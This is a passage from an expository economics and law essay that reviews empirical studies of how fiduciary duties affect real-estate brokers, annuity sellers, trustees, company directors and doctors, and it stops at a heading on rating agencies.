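In Virginia, brokers must disclose dual agency and obtain both clients' consent. Li and Waller examined whether brokers there still arranged sales so that they found the buyer themselves. Compared with listings that offered the buyer's broker a commission of more than 3 per cent, those offering between 2 and 2.5 per cent were 54 per cent more likely to sell within one firm, and those offering between 2.5 and 3 per cent were 43 per cent more likely. Listings with few photographs or comments were also more likely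 to sell within one firm.

A listing broker who wants both halves of the commission has reason to make a house less attractive to outside brokers, and the evidence on steering suggests that offering them a low commission does this. But owners may have made some of these choices themselves. An owner who negotiates a low total commission leaves less to offer the buyer's broker, and one who wants privacy may ask for fewer photographs. Li and Waller therefore call the practices debatable, and they do not show how often brokers used them against a client's wishes. At the least, the consent form did not eliminate a pattern that benefits listing brokers.

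Bonuses can add to the conflict. Li and Waller, citing Han and Hong, say that firms which reward agents for selling the firm's own listings give them a reason to show those houses first, even when another house would suit the buyer better. Kadiyali and colleagues saw no sign of such rewards on Long Island. A study of Florida would have to check whether firms introduced them after their agents became neutral.

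The largest recent estimate comes from Zillow, a property website, which analysed more than 15 million sales from 2023 to 2025, according to BAM's *Sellers in Dual-Agency Transactions Lost $1.49B over 3 Years, Zillow Finds*. Metro Atlanta CEO's *Selling with One Agent on Both Sides Cost Home Sellers $1.49 Billion* (2026) puts sellers' average loss at about $2,165 a home when one agent acted for both sides. That is about half a per cent of the price of a $400,000 house, well below the 8 per cent in Hawaii before disclosure.

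Dividing Zillow's total by the average loss gives about 690,000 dual-agency sales, a little under 5 per cent of those analysed. Shares in the older studies are much higher, so Zillow was probably counting something narrower, such as sales with the same individual agent on both sides. Zillow also has a stake in the result, since it uses the same analysis to criticise private listings, which keep houses off public websites like its own.

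### Measuring the loss of loyalty itself

None of these studies measured what happens to a client when her broker no longer owes her loyalty but the broker and commission stay the same. Florida's 2003 presumption offers a better test than its 1997 law, which also abolished disclosed dual agency and set new rules for buyers' brokers. The 2003 change left the permitted roles as they were, and neutral brokers had to keep explaining their role in writing for another five years.

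A researcher could compare house sales in northern Florida with sales just across the border in Georgia, before and after July 2003. Comparing the two whole states would be misleading because Florida's house prices rose unusually fast in the following years. Neighbouring counties are more likely to have had similar trends. Repeated sales of the same houses would help to separate changes in agents' service from changes in the mix of houses sold.

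The researcher would also need to know how many brokers changed roles, because a new default affects only those who follow it. Suppose the share of neutral brokers in northern Florida rose from 30 to 70 per cent while Georgia's stayed the same, and prices in Florida fell by 0.4 per cent relative to Georgia's. Only 40 per cent of sellers would have lost a loyal broker, so their estimated loss would be 0.4 per cent / 0.4 = 1 per cent each. Contracts or listing records like Jacksonville's could supply the shares, if they go back far enough.

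Detecting such effects requires many sales. If the prices of similar houses vary by 20 per cent, a study would need about 12,500 sales in each of its four groups (Florida and Georgia, before and after) to have a good chance of detecting a 1 per cent change in average prices. Detecting a 0.4 per cent change would require more than six times as many. Brobeck estimates that Florida has about 400,000 home sales a year, but only a small share of those are near the Georgia border.

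Agents' sales of their own homes could provide a second measure. A change in the duty owed to clients should not affect how an agent sells her own house, so if neutral brokers serve clients less well, the price gap between agents' homes and clients' homes should widen. If it grew by 1.5 percentage points in Florida and by 0.5 in Georgia, the estimated effect of the presumption would be 1 point. Because this method compares houses within each state, a boom in Florida would distort it much less than the first measure. But agents owned only about 3 per cent of the houses in Levitt and Syverson's Chicago data. At that rate, each group would need around 370,000 sales, or nearly a year of all Florida's sales.

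A comparison of prices alone would miss any harm that neutral brokers do to both buyers and sellers. The study should also record how long houses take to sell, how often one firm handles both sides of a sale and how often buyers later discover serious defects. If buyers found more defects and more sales stayed within one firm, clients would have lost something even if prices hardly moved.

The researcher could separate the effect of liability from that of the duty itself by looking separately at brokers who had faced a real risk of being sued. Sellers of expensive houses have more to recover and can better afford a lawyer, so the threat of a lawsuit should have deterred their brokers most. If service got worse only in those sales, the loss of liability would be the more likely cause. If it got equally worse in sales too small to justify a lawsuit, the duty itself had probably restrained brokers.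 But expensive houses also bring larger commissions, so the researcher would have to compare brokers with similar amounts to gain from putting their own interests ahead of the seller's.

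## Adding a duty of loyalty while commissions remain: evidence from financial advice

Florida released real-estate brokers from their duty of loyalty, whereas courts in many American states imposed one on people who sell investments and still let them earn commission. Courts in other states refused to do so, so researchers can compare what similar clients bought on either side of a state border.

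### Annuities and the people who sell them

An annuity is a contract in which a saver pays an insurance company and later receives an income, often for life. Most American annuities are deferred, meaning the money grows for some years before the payments begin. In a variable annuity, the saver chooses among investment funds and can usually pay extra for a guarantee. In a fixed indexed annuity, growth follows an index such as the S&P 500, with a cap on gains and protection against losses.

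Insurers pay sellers of variable annuities a commission, which is much higher on some annuities than on others. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2020) collects the maximum commissions that insurers disclosed between 2005 and 2020. The average was about 6 per cent of the sum invested. On a $100,000 sale, an annuity near the bottom of the range paid the seller about $3,000 and one near the top about $8,000. Savers' yearly charges ranged from 0.25 to 4.2 per cent of the balance, and annuities with higher charges tended to pay higher commissions.

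American law divides the sellers into two groups. Registered investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under federal law. Brokers work for broker-dealers, which are firms that sell investments, usually for commission. Brokers originally just carried out clients' orders, so their industry regulator required only that a recommendation be suitable for the client. Suppose two annuities would both suit a 60-year-old client, but the one with higher charges pays the broker $8,000 and the other pays $3,000. The suitability standard lets the broker recommend the one with higher charges, whereas a fiduciary must recommend whichever is better for the client. The $5,000 difference is the same as in the earlier example of an adviser's choice, where it outweighed a 2 per cent chance of a $100,000 sanction.

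Many people register as both brokers and investment advisers. These dually registered advisers also earn commission on annuities, which makes them a useful comparison group.

### Brokers on either side of a state border

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, studied 22,472 deferred annuities that one large company sold between 2013 and 2015. All the sales were in counties along borders where courts on one side had imposed a fiduciary duty on brokers and courts on the other had not. The final version, in *Econometrica* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025), has the same main results.

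A simple comparison across the border could mislead, because clients or other laws might differ between the states. Dually registered advisers serve as a comparison group, since they owe the same federal duty on both sides. This is a difference-in-differences design that uses the two sides of the border instead of periods before and after a change.

To compare annuities, Bhattacharya and colleagues calculated a risk-adjusted return for each sale, the fixed yearly interest rate that would be worth as much to the client as the annuity after allowing for charges, guarantees and the risk of the underlying funds. Brokers who owed the duty sold annuities with returns 0.20 percentage points higher than those sold by brokers across the border. Among dually registered advisers the difference was −0.06 points, small enough to be due to chance. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives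 an effect of 0.25 points after rounding, compared with an average return of 2.8 per cent.

Over 20 years, $100,000 grows to about $174,000 at 2.8 per cent and to about $182,000 at 3.05 per cent, so the effect would matter to a retired couple. But the estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a plausible range of roughly 0.03 to 0.47 percentage points.

Both groups could sell the same annuities on the same terms, so the improvement came from which ones they sold. Brokers with the duty sold fewer variable annuities and more fixed indexed ones. The variable annuities they did sell offered more funds, with better ratings. Surveys suggest that most people do not know which kind of adviser they are dealing with, so clients probably did not cause the change by bargaining harder, the way sellers in Hawaii may have after the disclosure law.

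This is evidence against the prediction that advisers under a new duty will write longer files but sell the same products. But the change may not have cost brokers much. According to Egan and colleagues, the average commission in 2016 was 6.36 per cent on variable annuities and 5.5 per cent on fixed indexed ones. On the average broker's sale in the border counties, about $119,000, selling a fixed indexed annuity instead of a variable one would have cost the broker and the firm around $1,000 combined. The duty might not have changed what brokers sold if the difference had been $5,000.

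The data also come from one company. If brokers with the duty stopped selling its worst annuities but sold a rival's instead, their clients would have gained less than estimated.

A fiduciary duty does not guarantee better products. On the side of the border where brokers had no fiduciary duty under state law, they sold annuities with risk-adjusted returns about 0.19 points higher than those sold by dually registered advisers, who were supposed to be fiduciaries everywhere. The two groups work for different kinds of firm and may have different clients, so Bhattacharya and colleagues compare how each group changes at the border and ignore the gap between them.

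Researchers disagree about what dually registered advisers owe their clients. Bhattacharya and colleagues write that these advisers cannot choose when their fiduciary duty applies. Egan and colleagues write that the weaker standard applies when such advisers act as brokers, including when they sell variable annuities. If Egan and colleagues are right, a state's fiduciary duty could have changed the conduct of both groups, and the comparison would understate its effect.

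### Fewer firms or better advice

The border counties with the duty also had about 16 per cent fewer broker-dealer firms. The average county had three, so the difference is about one firm for every two counties. The number of firms registered as both broker-dealers and investment advisers hardly differed.

The result for returns is harder to interpret because some firms left the market. A duty may make bad advice more expensive for firms, because clients can claim compensation for it. It may also raise every firm's overheads, however good its advice, because all firms need lawyers, training and records. If those overheads closed the worst firms, average advice would improve even if no broker changed a recommendation.

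Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to tell these effects apart. In the model, each firm has a kind of advice that suits its business best, and it opens in a county only if its profit there would exceed its fixed costs. The four imaginary firms below show how the test works.

| Firm | Return on the annuities it recommends | Yearly profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $60,000 |
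| B | 3% | $80,000 |
| C | 4% | $100,000 |
| D | 4.5% | $45,000 |

With fixed costs of $50,000, firms A, B and C open, D stays out, and the average return is 3 per cent. Suppose a new duty only raises fixed costs, to $70,000. Firm A closes and the average return rises to 3.5 per cent. Some of A's clients go to other firms, which might raise every firm's profit before fixed costs by a tenth. D could then earn $49,500, still far below its fixed costs. Gaining A's clients can never bring D into the market, because any rise in profits large enough to do so would have kept A open. Higher fixed costs can therefore remove firms from the market, but they cannot produce better advice than the best already on offer, which still returns 4 per cent.

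If the duty makes firms pay more in claims the worse their advice is, firm C has a reason to recommend annuities that return 4.3 per cent. If enough of the worst firms close, firm D may also gain enough clients to open. Either change produces returns above 4 per cent, which higher fixed costs alone could not do.

To look for such returns in the real sales, Bhattacharya and colleagues adjusted each return for the border, the month and the client's age, then counted sales that beat the expected return by more than 2 percentage points. These made up 0.6 per cent of brokers' sales without the duty and 1.6 per cent with it. The share did not change for dually registered advisers. The brokers' percentages represent few sales, about 14 and 37 if half of their 4,678 sales were made under the duty. But the same pattern appeared at each of the five cut-offs they tried, from 1 to 3 points.

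A different test, which compared offices of the same firm on either side of a border, was less conclusive. If the duty changes advice, offices on the side with the duty should recommend better annuities. Bhattacharya and colleagues found no difference in risk-adjusted returns within firms, although most other features of the annuities were better where the duty applied. They write that this result does not rule out an effect on advice and could be due to chance in which firms worked in more than one market.

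They then fitted the full model to the data and ran it with no duty, with the whole duty, and with only the higher cost of bad advice. The last version produced almost all of the improvement in returns, and firm closures accounted for only about 2 per cent of it. The number of firms dropped only when they added the higher fixed costs, which fell mainly on small local firms. The duty therefore seems to have improved advice mostly by changing what brokers recommended.

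The finding about fixed costs may be the less secure of the two. Egan and colleagues report that a 2020 version of the study found no strong evidence that these costs were higher, so the result may depend on later changes to the method.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also used the model to simulate other rules. A duty three times as strict would improve advice further, but it would lower the chance that a given broker-dealer opens in a county by about 0.8 percentage points, from 9 per cent. Shutting out the worst firms would help clients less, because the remaining firms would have no reason to change their advice.

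Pay may not have stayed fixed. No court banned or reduced commissions, but Bhattacharya and colleagues could not see the contracts that set them, and a firm worried about claims might have stopped paying its brokers extra for variable annuities. In the model, such a change counts as one way a duty makes bad advice less profitable. The study therefore measures the effect of the duty together with any changes in pay that firms made in response.

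The state's duty certainly changed brokers' liability. A client who loses money can complain to a regulator, go to arbitration or sometimes sue, and can rely on the duty even if she first learns of it from her lawyer. Defending a claim is expensive even for a broker who wins. The result fits the view that duties change behaviour by raising the expected sanction, though some brokers may also have come to believe they should put clients first.

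### The Labor Department's 2016 rule

In 2015, President Obama announced a national plan to make brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement savings. The US Department of Labor, which regulates workplace pensions, wrote the rule. Egan and colleagues used the rule to study variable annuities, after measuring how strongly commissions affected sales under the older standard.

They estimated that cutting an annuity's yearly charges by 1 percentage point was associated with 42 per cent higher sales. Over 15 years, with future money discounted at 8 per cent a year, that cut is worth 8.56 per cent of the sum invested. A gain to the investor worth 1 per cent of the sum invested was therefore associated with 42 / 8.56 = 4.9 per cent higher sales. An increase of the same size in the broker's commission was associated with 18 per cent higher sales, so sales were almost four times as sensitive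 to the broker's interests as to the investor's (18 / 4.9 = 3.7).

High-commission annuities might have had attractions that the data missed, so Egan and colleagues compared versions of the same annuity. In 2012, the insurer Prudential sold two versions of one annuity with the same 59 funds and guarantees. One locked up the saver's money for four years and paid the broker 5.5 per cent. The other had no lock-up, cost the saver an extra 0.05 per cent a year and paid the broker 2 per cent. In the last quarter of 2012, sales were $3.18 billion for the first version and $240 million for the second. Some savers may have preferred the first version's slightly lower charge, but that hardly explains a thirteenfold difference in sales. Across all the sets of versions they compared, sales again rose with the commission.

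The new rule required brokers to give prudent advice in the client's best interest, avoid misleading statements and accept only reasonable pay. Accepting commission would normally have broken the rule, but the Department allowed firms to keep paying it if they acknowledged their fiduciary duty to the client, disclosed their conflicts of interest and adopted policies to limit them. Firms that broke these commitments risked class actions and civil penalties.

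| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February 2015 | Obama announces the plan |
| 14 April 2015 | The Department proposes the rule |
| 8 April 2016 | The Department issues the final rule |
| 9 June 2017 | Part of the rule takes effect, with little enforcement |
| 15 March 2018 | A federal appeals court strikes the rule down |
| 7 July 2020 | The Department formally restores the earlier rule |

Between the first three months of 2015 and the same months of 2016, sales of variable annuities fell by 52 per cent in the most expensive quarter of the market and by 9 per cent in the cheapest quarter. The difference, 43 percentage points, is the simplest estimate of the rule's effect, but it may be too large. If a broker moves a client from an expensive annuity to a cheap one, sales fall in the first group and rise in the second, so the comparison counts the switch twice.

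The whole fall took place before the Department issued the final rule, so no broker yet owed the new duty or could be penalised for breaking it. Firms may have been preparing for future penalties. In a Deloitte survey published in March 2016, 78 per cent of brokerages and similar firms had begun to plan or make changes, and several insurers later blamed the rule for lower sales. Some brokers may also have responded to the president's criticism of conflicted advice, as the expressive view predicts. These explanations are hard to separate because the announcement carried both a moral message and a warning about future lawsuits.

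The average charge that savers paid was already falling before 2015, so the market may have been changing anyway. When Egan and colleagues removed that earlier trend, they found a sharp extra drop in 2016 and 2017, which had gradually disappeared by early 2020. The rule may therefore have made a change that was already under way happen a few years sooner.

Other results do suggest that the rule had an effect. An annuity with charges 0.1 percentage points higher sold 5.8 per cent less before 2016 and 11.2 per cent less from 2016 onwards. The sensitivity of sales to charges had been steady in 2014 and 2015, and the increase remained when Egan and colleagues excluded the period between the announcement and the final rule. The share of investors' complaints that alleged a breach of fiduciary duty also roughly doubled in the years after the proposal.

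Insurers contributed to the change by withdrawing expensive annuities and introducing cheaper ones, partly to limit their own legal risk. That part of the change is not evidence that brokers became more loyal. But the average charge on annuities that people bought fell faster than the average charge on those available, so brokers or their clients must also have been choosing cheaper ones.

Sales did not return to the old pattern after the court struck the rule down. Some threat of liability remained, however, so this is not strong evidence of an expressive effect. States were considering their own rules, and in 2018 Massachusetts brought a case against a firm for ignoring policies it had adopted to comply with the federal rule. Insurers had also already paid to redesign their products, so they had little reason to bring back the old ones.

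Commission rates were closer to fixed here than in the study of state borders. Egan and colleagues found no significant change in the maximum commissions that insurers disclosed. Many brokers probably earned less per sale because they chose to sell more annuities with low charges and commissions and fewer with high ones. However, the disclosed maximum may differ from what a broker receives after the firm takes its share, and the insurer Voya reported that it had "modified our sales and compensation practice" because of the rule, so the terms of some brokers' pay did change.

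Among annuities with similar charges and features, those with higher commissions outsold the others by about the same margin after 2016 as before. A client's lawyer can easily find a high charge and compare it with others, but would find it much harder to show that a broker chose between two similar annuities because one paid more. The duty seems to have restrained brokers only where disloyalty was easy to prove, as the deterrence view predicts.

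### Misconduct by brokers

In *From Conflict to Trust*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Oregon, Yuan (2025) examined the disciplinary records of brokers who sold investments of all kinds, not only annuities. The records come from public databases covering about 1.5 million advisers between 2005 and 2022. Yuan counted only confirmed cases, such as settled customer disputes, regulatory penalties and dismissals after allegations of wrongdoing.

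Yuan used Finke and Langdon's 2012 classification of state law, which Bhattacharya and colleagues also used. Under this classification, fourteen states, including Arizona, New York and Oregon, imposed no fiduciary duty on brokers, and the rest imposed a full or partial one. In border counties between 2005 and 2015, the share of brokers with a case in a given year was 0.16 percentage points lower where the state imposed a duty, which is nearly a third of the average share of about 0.5 per cent.

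The 2016 rule should have made the most difference in the fourteen states, because brokers elsewhere already owed some form of the duty. Yuan compared border counties in the two groups of states from 2013 to 2020. In the counties where the duty was new, the share of brokers with a case fell by about a fifth more than in the others, and cases per broker fell by about 40 per cent more. The larger fall in cases suggests that the rule mainly led brokers who still offended to do so less often. For a county with 250 brokers, a fall of 0.003 cases per broker a year and an average loss of $400,000 a case, Yuan estimates a saving of $300,000 a year (250 × 0.003 × $400,000).

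The difference between the two groups became noticeable only in 2018, the year the court struck the rule down. Yuan attributes the delay to the time misconduct takes to come to light. That is reasonable, since a client may not discover a bad investment for years, but the lag makes it harder to link the fall to a particular rule.

The effect was larger in counties where people said they trusted others and where brokers were less likely to lose their jobs after misconduct. Brokers in such counties have less to fear from watchful clients or employers. This fits the earlier inequality, because adding a sanction changes little where reputation already deters most misconduct.

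Pay changed in this case. Firms could avoid many of the rule's conditions by charging clients a yearly fee on their savings, but brokers had to register as investment advisers to do so. The share of dually registered advisers rose by about 1.7 percentage points more in counties where the duty was new. A broker who moves to a yearly fee no longer earns extra by selling a high-commission fund. The duty may therefore have reduced misconduct partly by changing how brokers were paid.

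Yuan found similar changes among mutual funds that invest in the bonds of a single state. After 2016, funds from the fourteen states sold a smaller share of their assets through brokers on commission. The yearly returns of their broker-sold versions also rose by about 0.15 percentage points relative to those of other states' funds. Charges fell by only about 0.01 points, so they explain little of the improvement. Funds may have closed their weaker broker-sold versions, as Yuan suggests, but the bonds of those states may also have done better.

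### Industry objections

Brokerage firms opposed the 2016 rule, arguing that regulators already supervised brokers closely and that a new duty would add paperwork and legal costs without changing advice. In the border study, the duty did raise costs, particularly for small local firms, but it also appears to have improved what brokers recommended.

Finke and Langdon's work is often cited as evidence that a fiduciary duty makes little difference. They classified state law and surveyed brokers in states with a strict duty and in states with none. By the usual account, the two groups gave similar answers about the clients they served, the products they could offer and the cost of compliance. Bhattacharya and colleagues, however, describe the work as showing that advisers felt constrained by the duty.

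Even if the survey found no difference, it could be consistent with the later results. A broker may not notice, or may not admit, that the law affects a recommendation. An improvement of 0.25 points in average returns could come from a modest shift in the mix of annuities, which a broker might not think of as a constraint. Small surveys also miss small differences. Finding no difference would be stronger evidence against the industry's warning that a duty would force brokers to abandon poorer clients. It would also suggest that brokers could still earn commission under a strict duty, though not that commission rates were the same.

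The industry's other main objection was that higher costs could make small clients unprofitable, because advising someone with $10,000 to invest takes almost as much work as advising someone with $100,000. Yuan notes that the number of advisers in Britain fell by a quarter after its commission ban.

Egan and colleagues tested the objection by comparing sales of variable annuities with low and high minimum investments. If brokers had dropped small clients, annuities with low minimums should have lost more sales, but they did not. This is reassuring but indirect, because the data did not show how much each client invested. Yuan found no fall in the number of brokers or firms in the counties that were new to the duty, but fewer new brokers started work there, so a shortage of advisers could develop slowly.

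Some people did stop buying annuities. Sales of variable and fixed indexed annuities together fell by about 5 per cent after the rule's announcement, while the average buyer's risk-adjusted return rose by up to 0.3 percentage points a year. Egan and colleagues calculated how badly the missing 5 per cent would have to fare to cancel the gain to the other 95 per cent:

*(95 × 0.3) / 5 = 5.7 percentage points a year*

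Few people would lose that much by putting their savings elsewhere, so investors as a whole probably gained. But the calculation weights each group's losses and gains equally. If those who left were mostly people with small savings and no other source of advice, a government might care more about their losses.

### Regulation Best Interest and later federal rules

After the court's decision, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a milder rule for brokers. Regulation Best Interest, which took effect on 30 June 2020, requires brokers to act in a retail client's best interest when they recommend an investment or a type of account, but it does not impose a full fiduciary duty. Critics say its general principles are too open to interpretation by firms. The rule does not cover insurance products that are not registered as securities, including many fixed annuities.

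Bhattacharya and colleagues' model suggests why vagueness could matter. A regulation that makes firms keep more records but gives clients no stronger claim against bad advice raises fixed costs without increasing what firms stand to lose by being disloyal. Some firms may then close while the rest go on recommending the same products.

Yuan compared misconduct in the three years before and the three years after the regulation was introduced. If it had raised standards, misconduct should have fallen most in the states that had imposed no duty of their own. Instead, misconduct rose slightly in those states relative to the others, although only some versions of the estimate came close to statistical significance. Yuan attributes the rise to firms preparing for a stricter rule and then relaxing when they saw the final one.

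The rise may instead show the effect of the 2016 rule wearing off, since firms were still adjusting to that rule during some of the earlier years. The pandemic may also have contributed, because it disrupted financial markets and the handling of complaints in the later years. Yuan did not measure commissions separately around the new regulation, so the test cannot show whether pay stayed fixed. The test gives no sign that Regulation Best Interest reduced misconduct, but it is too weak to establish that the regulation failed.

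The Department of Labor tried again in April 2024 with its Retirement Security Rule, which would have made more brokers fiduciaries from that September. Legal challenges stopped it from taking effect, and it was still on hold in May 2025. Without the rule, the Department's older test applies, and it treats a broker as a fiduciary only if the broker advises on a retirement account regularly. A broker who advises a client once, to move her life savings out of her employer's pension plan, can therefore earn commission on the whole sum without owing her a fiduciary duty.

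## Rewritten duties for trustees, company directors, doctors and rating agencies

American courts and legislatures have rewritten the duties of trustees, company directors, doctors and rating agencies without changing the basis of their pay. Much of their work leaves records that a court can later read. A trustee's accounts list every share and bond, a hospital keeps notes on each operation, and investors can look up a company's credit rating. Such records may matter, because after the Labor Department's 2016 rule brokers sold fewer annuities with high charges, which a client's lawyer could easily look up, but still favoured those with high commissions.

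| | Old duty | New duty | Usual basis of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Avoid speculative investments, each judged alone | Choose a diversified portfolio that suits the trust | A percentage of the trust's assets |
| Directors of Delaware companies close to insolvency | Serve the company and its shareholders | Serve the whole company, including its creditors | Tied mainly to shareholders' interests |
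| Doctors | Follow the practice of local doctors | Follow national practice | Often a fee for each service |
| Rating agencies | Do not issue a rating known to be false, or with reckless disregard for its accuracy | Do not knowingly or recklessly skip a reasonable investigation | A fee from the company that issues the bond |

Only the directors and the rating agencies had a clear financial reason to resist their new duties. The trustee and doctor cases are better evidence on whether agents do what a duty requires than on whether a duty can outweigh a commission.

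### Trustees and the move into shares

A trustee manages property for someone else, as when a bank invests a dead man's savings for his widow. Before the 1990s, most American states applied the "prudent man" rule to trustees' investments. Courts looked at each investment separately and regarded many shares as speculative. A trustee could be liable for one share that fell, even if it had made sense as part of the whole portfolio. Government bonds carried little legal risk, although inflation could erode their value. *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2017) describes a 1931 New Jersey case in which a court faulted executors for keeping shares after a death in August 1929. The court thought it had been common knowledge that "a crash was almost sure to occur".

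The new "prudent investor" rule appeared in an authoritative summary of trust law in 1992, and all but three states had adopted it by 2001. Under the rule, trustees must diversify and choose a level of risk that suits the trust, and courts must judge each investment as part of the whole portfolio.

Trustees' fees gave them little reason to prefer shares under either rule. Suppose a trustee charges 1 per cent a year on a $1 million trust, and shares return 3 percentage points a year more than bonds. Moving the whole trust from bonds into shares would raise the next year's fee by about $300. Under the old rule, it could also have made the trustee liable for many thousands of dollars if the shares fell.

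States adopted the rule in different years, so researchers could compare banks in states that had changed their law with banks in states that had not. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2007), in *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?*, used data from 1986 to 1997 and found that the reform raised the proportion of trust assets held in shares by about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points. Their 2017 study extended the data to 2008 and put the increase at 3.3 percentage points, or about $33,000 of a $1 million trust. Both they and Hankins and colleagues, whose work they cite, found that the effect grew over time.

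The main rival explanation is the stock-market boom of the 1990s, but the boom affected every state at once, and the estimate depends on differences between states in the same year. Shares rose from an average of 50 per cent of trust assets in 1986–1994 to 67 per cent in 1995–2000, and the reform accounts for only about a fifth of that rise. Bank mergers are harder to dismiss, because a merged bank may report trusts from several states together. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff still found an increase of 2.4 percentage points at banks with medium-sized trusts when they used only the years up to 1997, when a federal law opened the way to more interstate mergers.

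Banks with the smallest trusts did not significantly increase their shareholdings. A small trust may be a beneficiary's only income, so the new rule gave its trustee no reason to take more risk. If trustees had only lost their fear of lawsuits, they might have bought more shares for trusts of all sizes. The pattern suggests that many trustees followed the rule's instruction to suit the portfolio to the trust, though the data cover only the average size of each bank's trusts, not the beneficiaries' circumstances.

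Some legal scholars blamed the reform for excessive shareholdings before the 2008 crash and proposed going back to lists of approved investments. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff doubt that trustees were careless. After the reform, trust values followed the market less closely in good years, which suggests that trustees sold some shares as prices rose. In bad years, trust values still fell with the market. Whether beneficiaries were better off with more shares depends on how much risk they should have taken, which Schanzenbach and Sitkoff do not try to settle.

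### Directors of companies close to insolvency

Shareholders and creditors can want different things from a company in trouble. Suppose a company has assets worth $110 million and owes $100 million. A cautious plan would keep the assets' value at $110 million. A gamble has an even chance of raising it to $150 million or cutting it to $50 million.

| | Creditors receive | Shareholders receive | Total |
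|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | $100m | $10m | $110m |
| Gamble succeeds | $100m | $50m | $150m |
| Gamble fails | $50m | $0 | $50m |
| Gamble, on average | $75m | $25m | $100m |

Directors who serve only the shareholders should gamble, even though the gamble loses $10 million on average. For a similar reason, shareholders may refuse to put new money into a sound project, because part of the gain would go to the creditors by making their loans safer.

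Lawyers had read Delaware law to mean that directors owed creditors no fiduciary duty until the company was insolvent. That changed in 1991 with *Credit Lyonnais v. Pathe Communications*, a dispute over the film company MGM. MGM had gone bankrupt within months of a takeover financed heavily with debt, and the French bank Credit Lyonnais lent it money to help it recover. The bank then used its rights under an agreement with MGM's main shareholder, Pathe, to replace the chief executive. Pathe's owners complained that the new chief executive favoured the bank. The judge, William Allen, rejected the claim and wrote that directors of a company "in the vicinity of insolvency" owe their duty to the whole enterprise.

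Becker and Strömberg (2012), in *Fiduciary Duties and Equity-Debtholder Conflicts*, used the ruling as a natural experiment because it bound only companies incorporated in Delaware, which made up 44 per cent of the 6,608 in their data. They compared how these companies and those incorporated elsewhere changed between 1989–1991 and 1992–1994, and split each group by how close the companies were to default. The table shows how Delaware companies changed relative to the rest.

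| | Closer to default | Further from default |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, as a share of assets | +0.48 points | +0.31 points, weak evidence |
| New shares issued, as a share of assets | +0.89 points | No clear change |
| Volatility of return on assets | −0.76 points | Increase |

The first column fits a shift towards creditors' interests. Troubled Delaware companies increased capital spending, which averaged 6.4 per cent of assets, by about 7 per cent. Lenders seem to have relied on the new duty too. New bonds from Delaware companies became 11 percentage points less likely to contain covenants, which are contract terms that restrict the borrower. Becker and Strömberg found no change in dividends or in the interest companies paid. On the day of the announcement, Delaware companies' shares rose by 0.6 per cent relative to others, so investors apparently expected the ruling to do more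 than move money from shareholders to creditors.

The second column raises doubts because companies far from insolvency should have had little reason to change, yet their investment also seems to have risen. If that rise had another cause that affected all Delaware companies equally, the ruling's effect on investment was only 0.48 − 0.31 = 0.17 points. Delaware companies were larger on average and may have recovered differently from the recession of 1990–91. Becker and Strömberg have no good explanation for the increase in volatility among safer companies, and the fall among troubled ones disappears under two of their four definitions of distress. The evidence on new shares is clearer because only the troubled companies changed.

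The ruling did not address directors' pay, but pay is a further uncertainty because the accounting, share-price and bond data do not show how each company paid its directors.

The duty may also have worked by reducing the threat of lawsuits. *Did the Delaware Supreme Court Break the 'Directors' Shield'?* (2007) describes the ruling as a "shield" against shareholders who sued directors for protecting creditors. A director who already preferred the cautious plan could choose it with less fear of being sued. Friedland and Silberglied, the practising lawyers who wrote the article, add that courts around the country adopted the same view and that lawyers advised boards on that basis. The law review article *Directors' Duties to Creditors* (2003) called the idea of a shift in duties "commonplace". If other states' courts had adopted the idea by 1994, the comparison with Delaware would understate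 the effect.

Delaware's courts partly reversed course in 2004 and 2007. According to Becker and Strömberg, creditors lost the ability to sue directors for breach of duty, but directors kept their defence against shareholders. The later case, *Gheewalla*, could be used to test whether this reversal changed directors' behaviour. The LSTA, a trade body for the American loan market, summarises a paper arguing that such rulings encouraged companies to move assets out of their lenders' reach. But lenders had also agreed to looser contracts, so the companies might have moved the assets even under the old duty.

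### Doctors and the national standard of care

American courts used to judge a doctor accused of negligence by the customs of local doctors. Under this "locality rule", as Frakes explains in an appendix to his study, a patient also had to find a local doctor willing to testify against a colleague. State after state replaced local custom with a national standard, so a surgeon could no longer defend a failure to operate by showing that doctors in his region rarely performed the operation.

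Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, compared each state's use of various treatments and tests with the national rate. Adopting the national standard reduced the gap by 30 to 50 per cent. If doctors nationally perform an operation on 100 in every 10,000 patients and a state's doctors perform it on 60, that reduction would bring the state's figure to between 72 and 80.

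The new rule also made negligence easier to prove, since patients could call experts from elsewhere. A greater fear of lawsuits could have changed treatment even if the standard had stayed the same, but it would not easily explain why treatment moved towards the national rate, which is what the new standard rewarded. The spread of medical knowledge could also have caused the convergence, but only if it reached each state at about the time its law changed, or if states changed their laws because their doctors were already adopting national practice.

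A second study, *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes and colleagues, 2015), found that surgery rates in individual counties also moved towards the national rate, especially in rural counties. *The Impact of National Medical Liability Standards on Local Access*, a conference paper, reports that surgeons became a larger share of doctors in places where they had been scarce, though their share did not fall where they had been plentiful. This may explain some of the change in surgery rates, because an area that gains surgeons will probably see more surgery even if no doctor there changes their habits.

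Earlier research on malpractice law had mostly studied caps on damages, which reduce the sanction but don't change the standard, and had found limited effects on treatment. Frakes and Jena suggest this is because courts largely judge doctors by what other doctors do, so a doctor who follows custom is fairly safe whether the possible award is $100,000 or $1 million. If courts apply a different custom, the same doctor is at risk until he changes his practice. Here, the choice of what to penalise seems to have mattered more than the likelihood and size of the penalty, which the deterrence account concentrates on.

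Doctors who move closer to the national average do not necessarily treat patients better. If the national rate of an operation is too high, doctors in states where it used to be rare will now perform more unnecessary surgery, and doing so will lower their legal risk.

### Rating agencies after the Dodd-Frank Act

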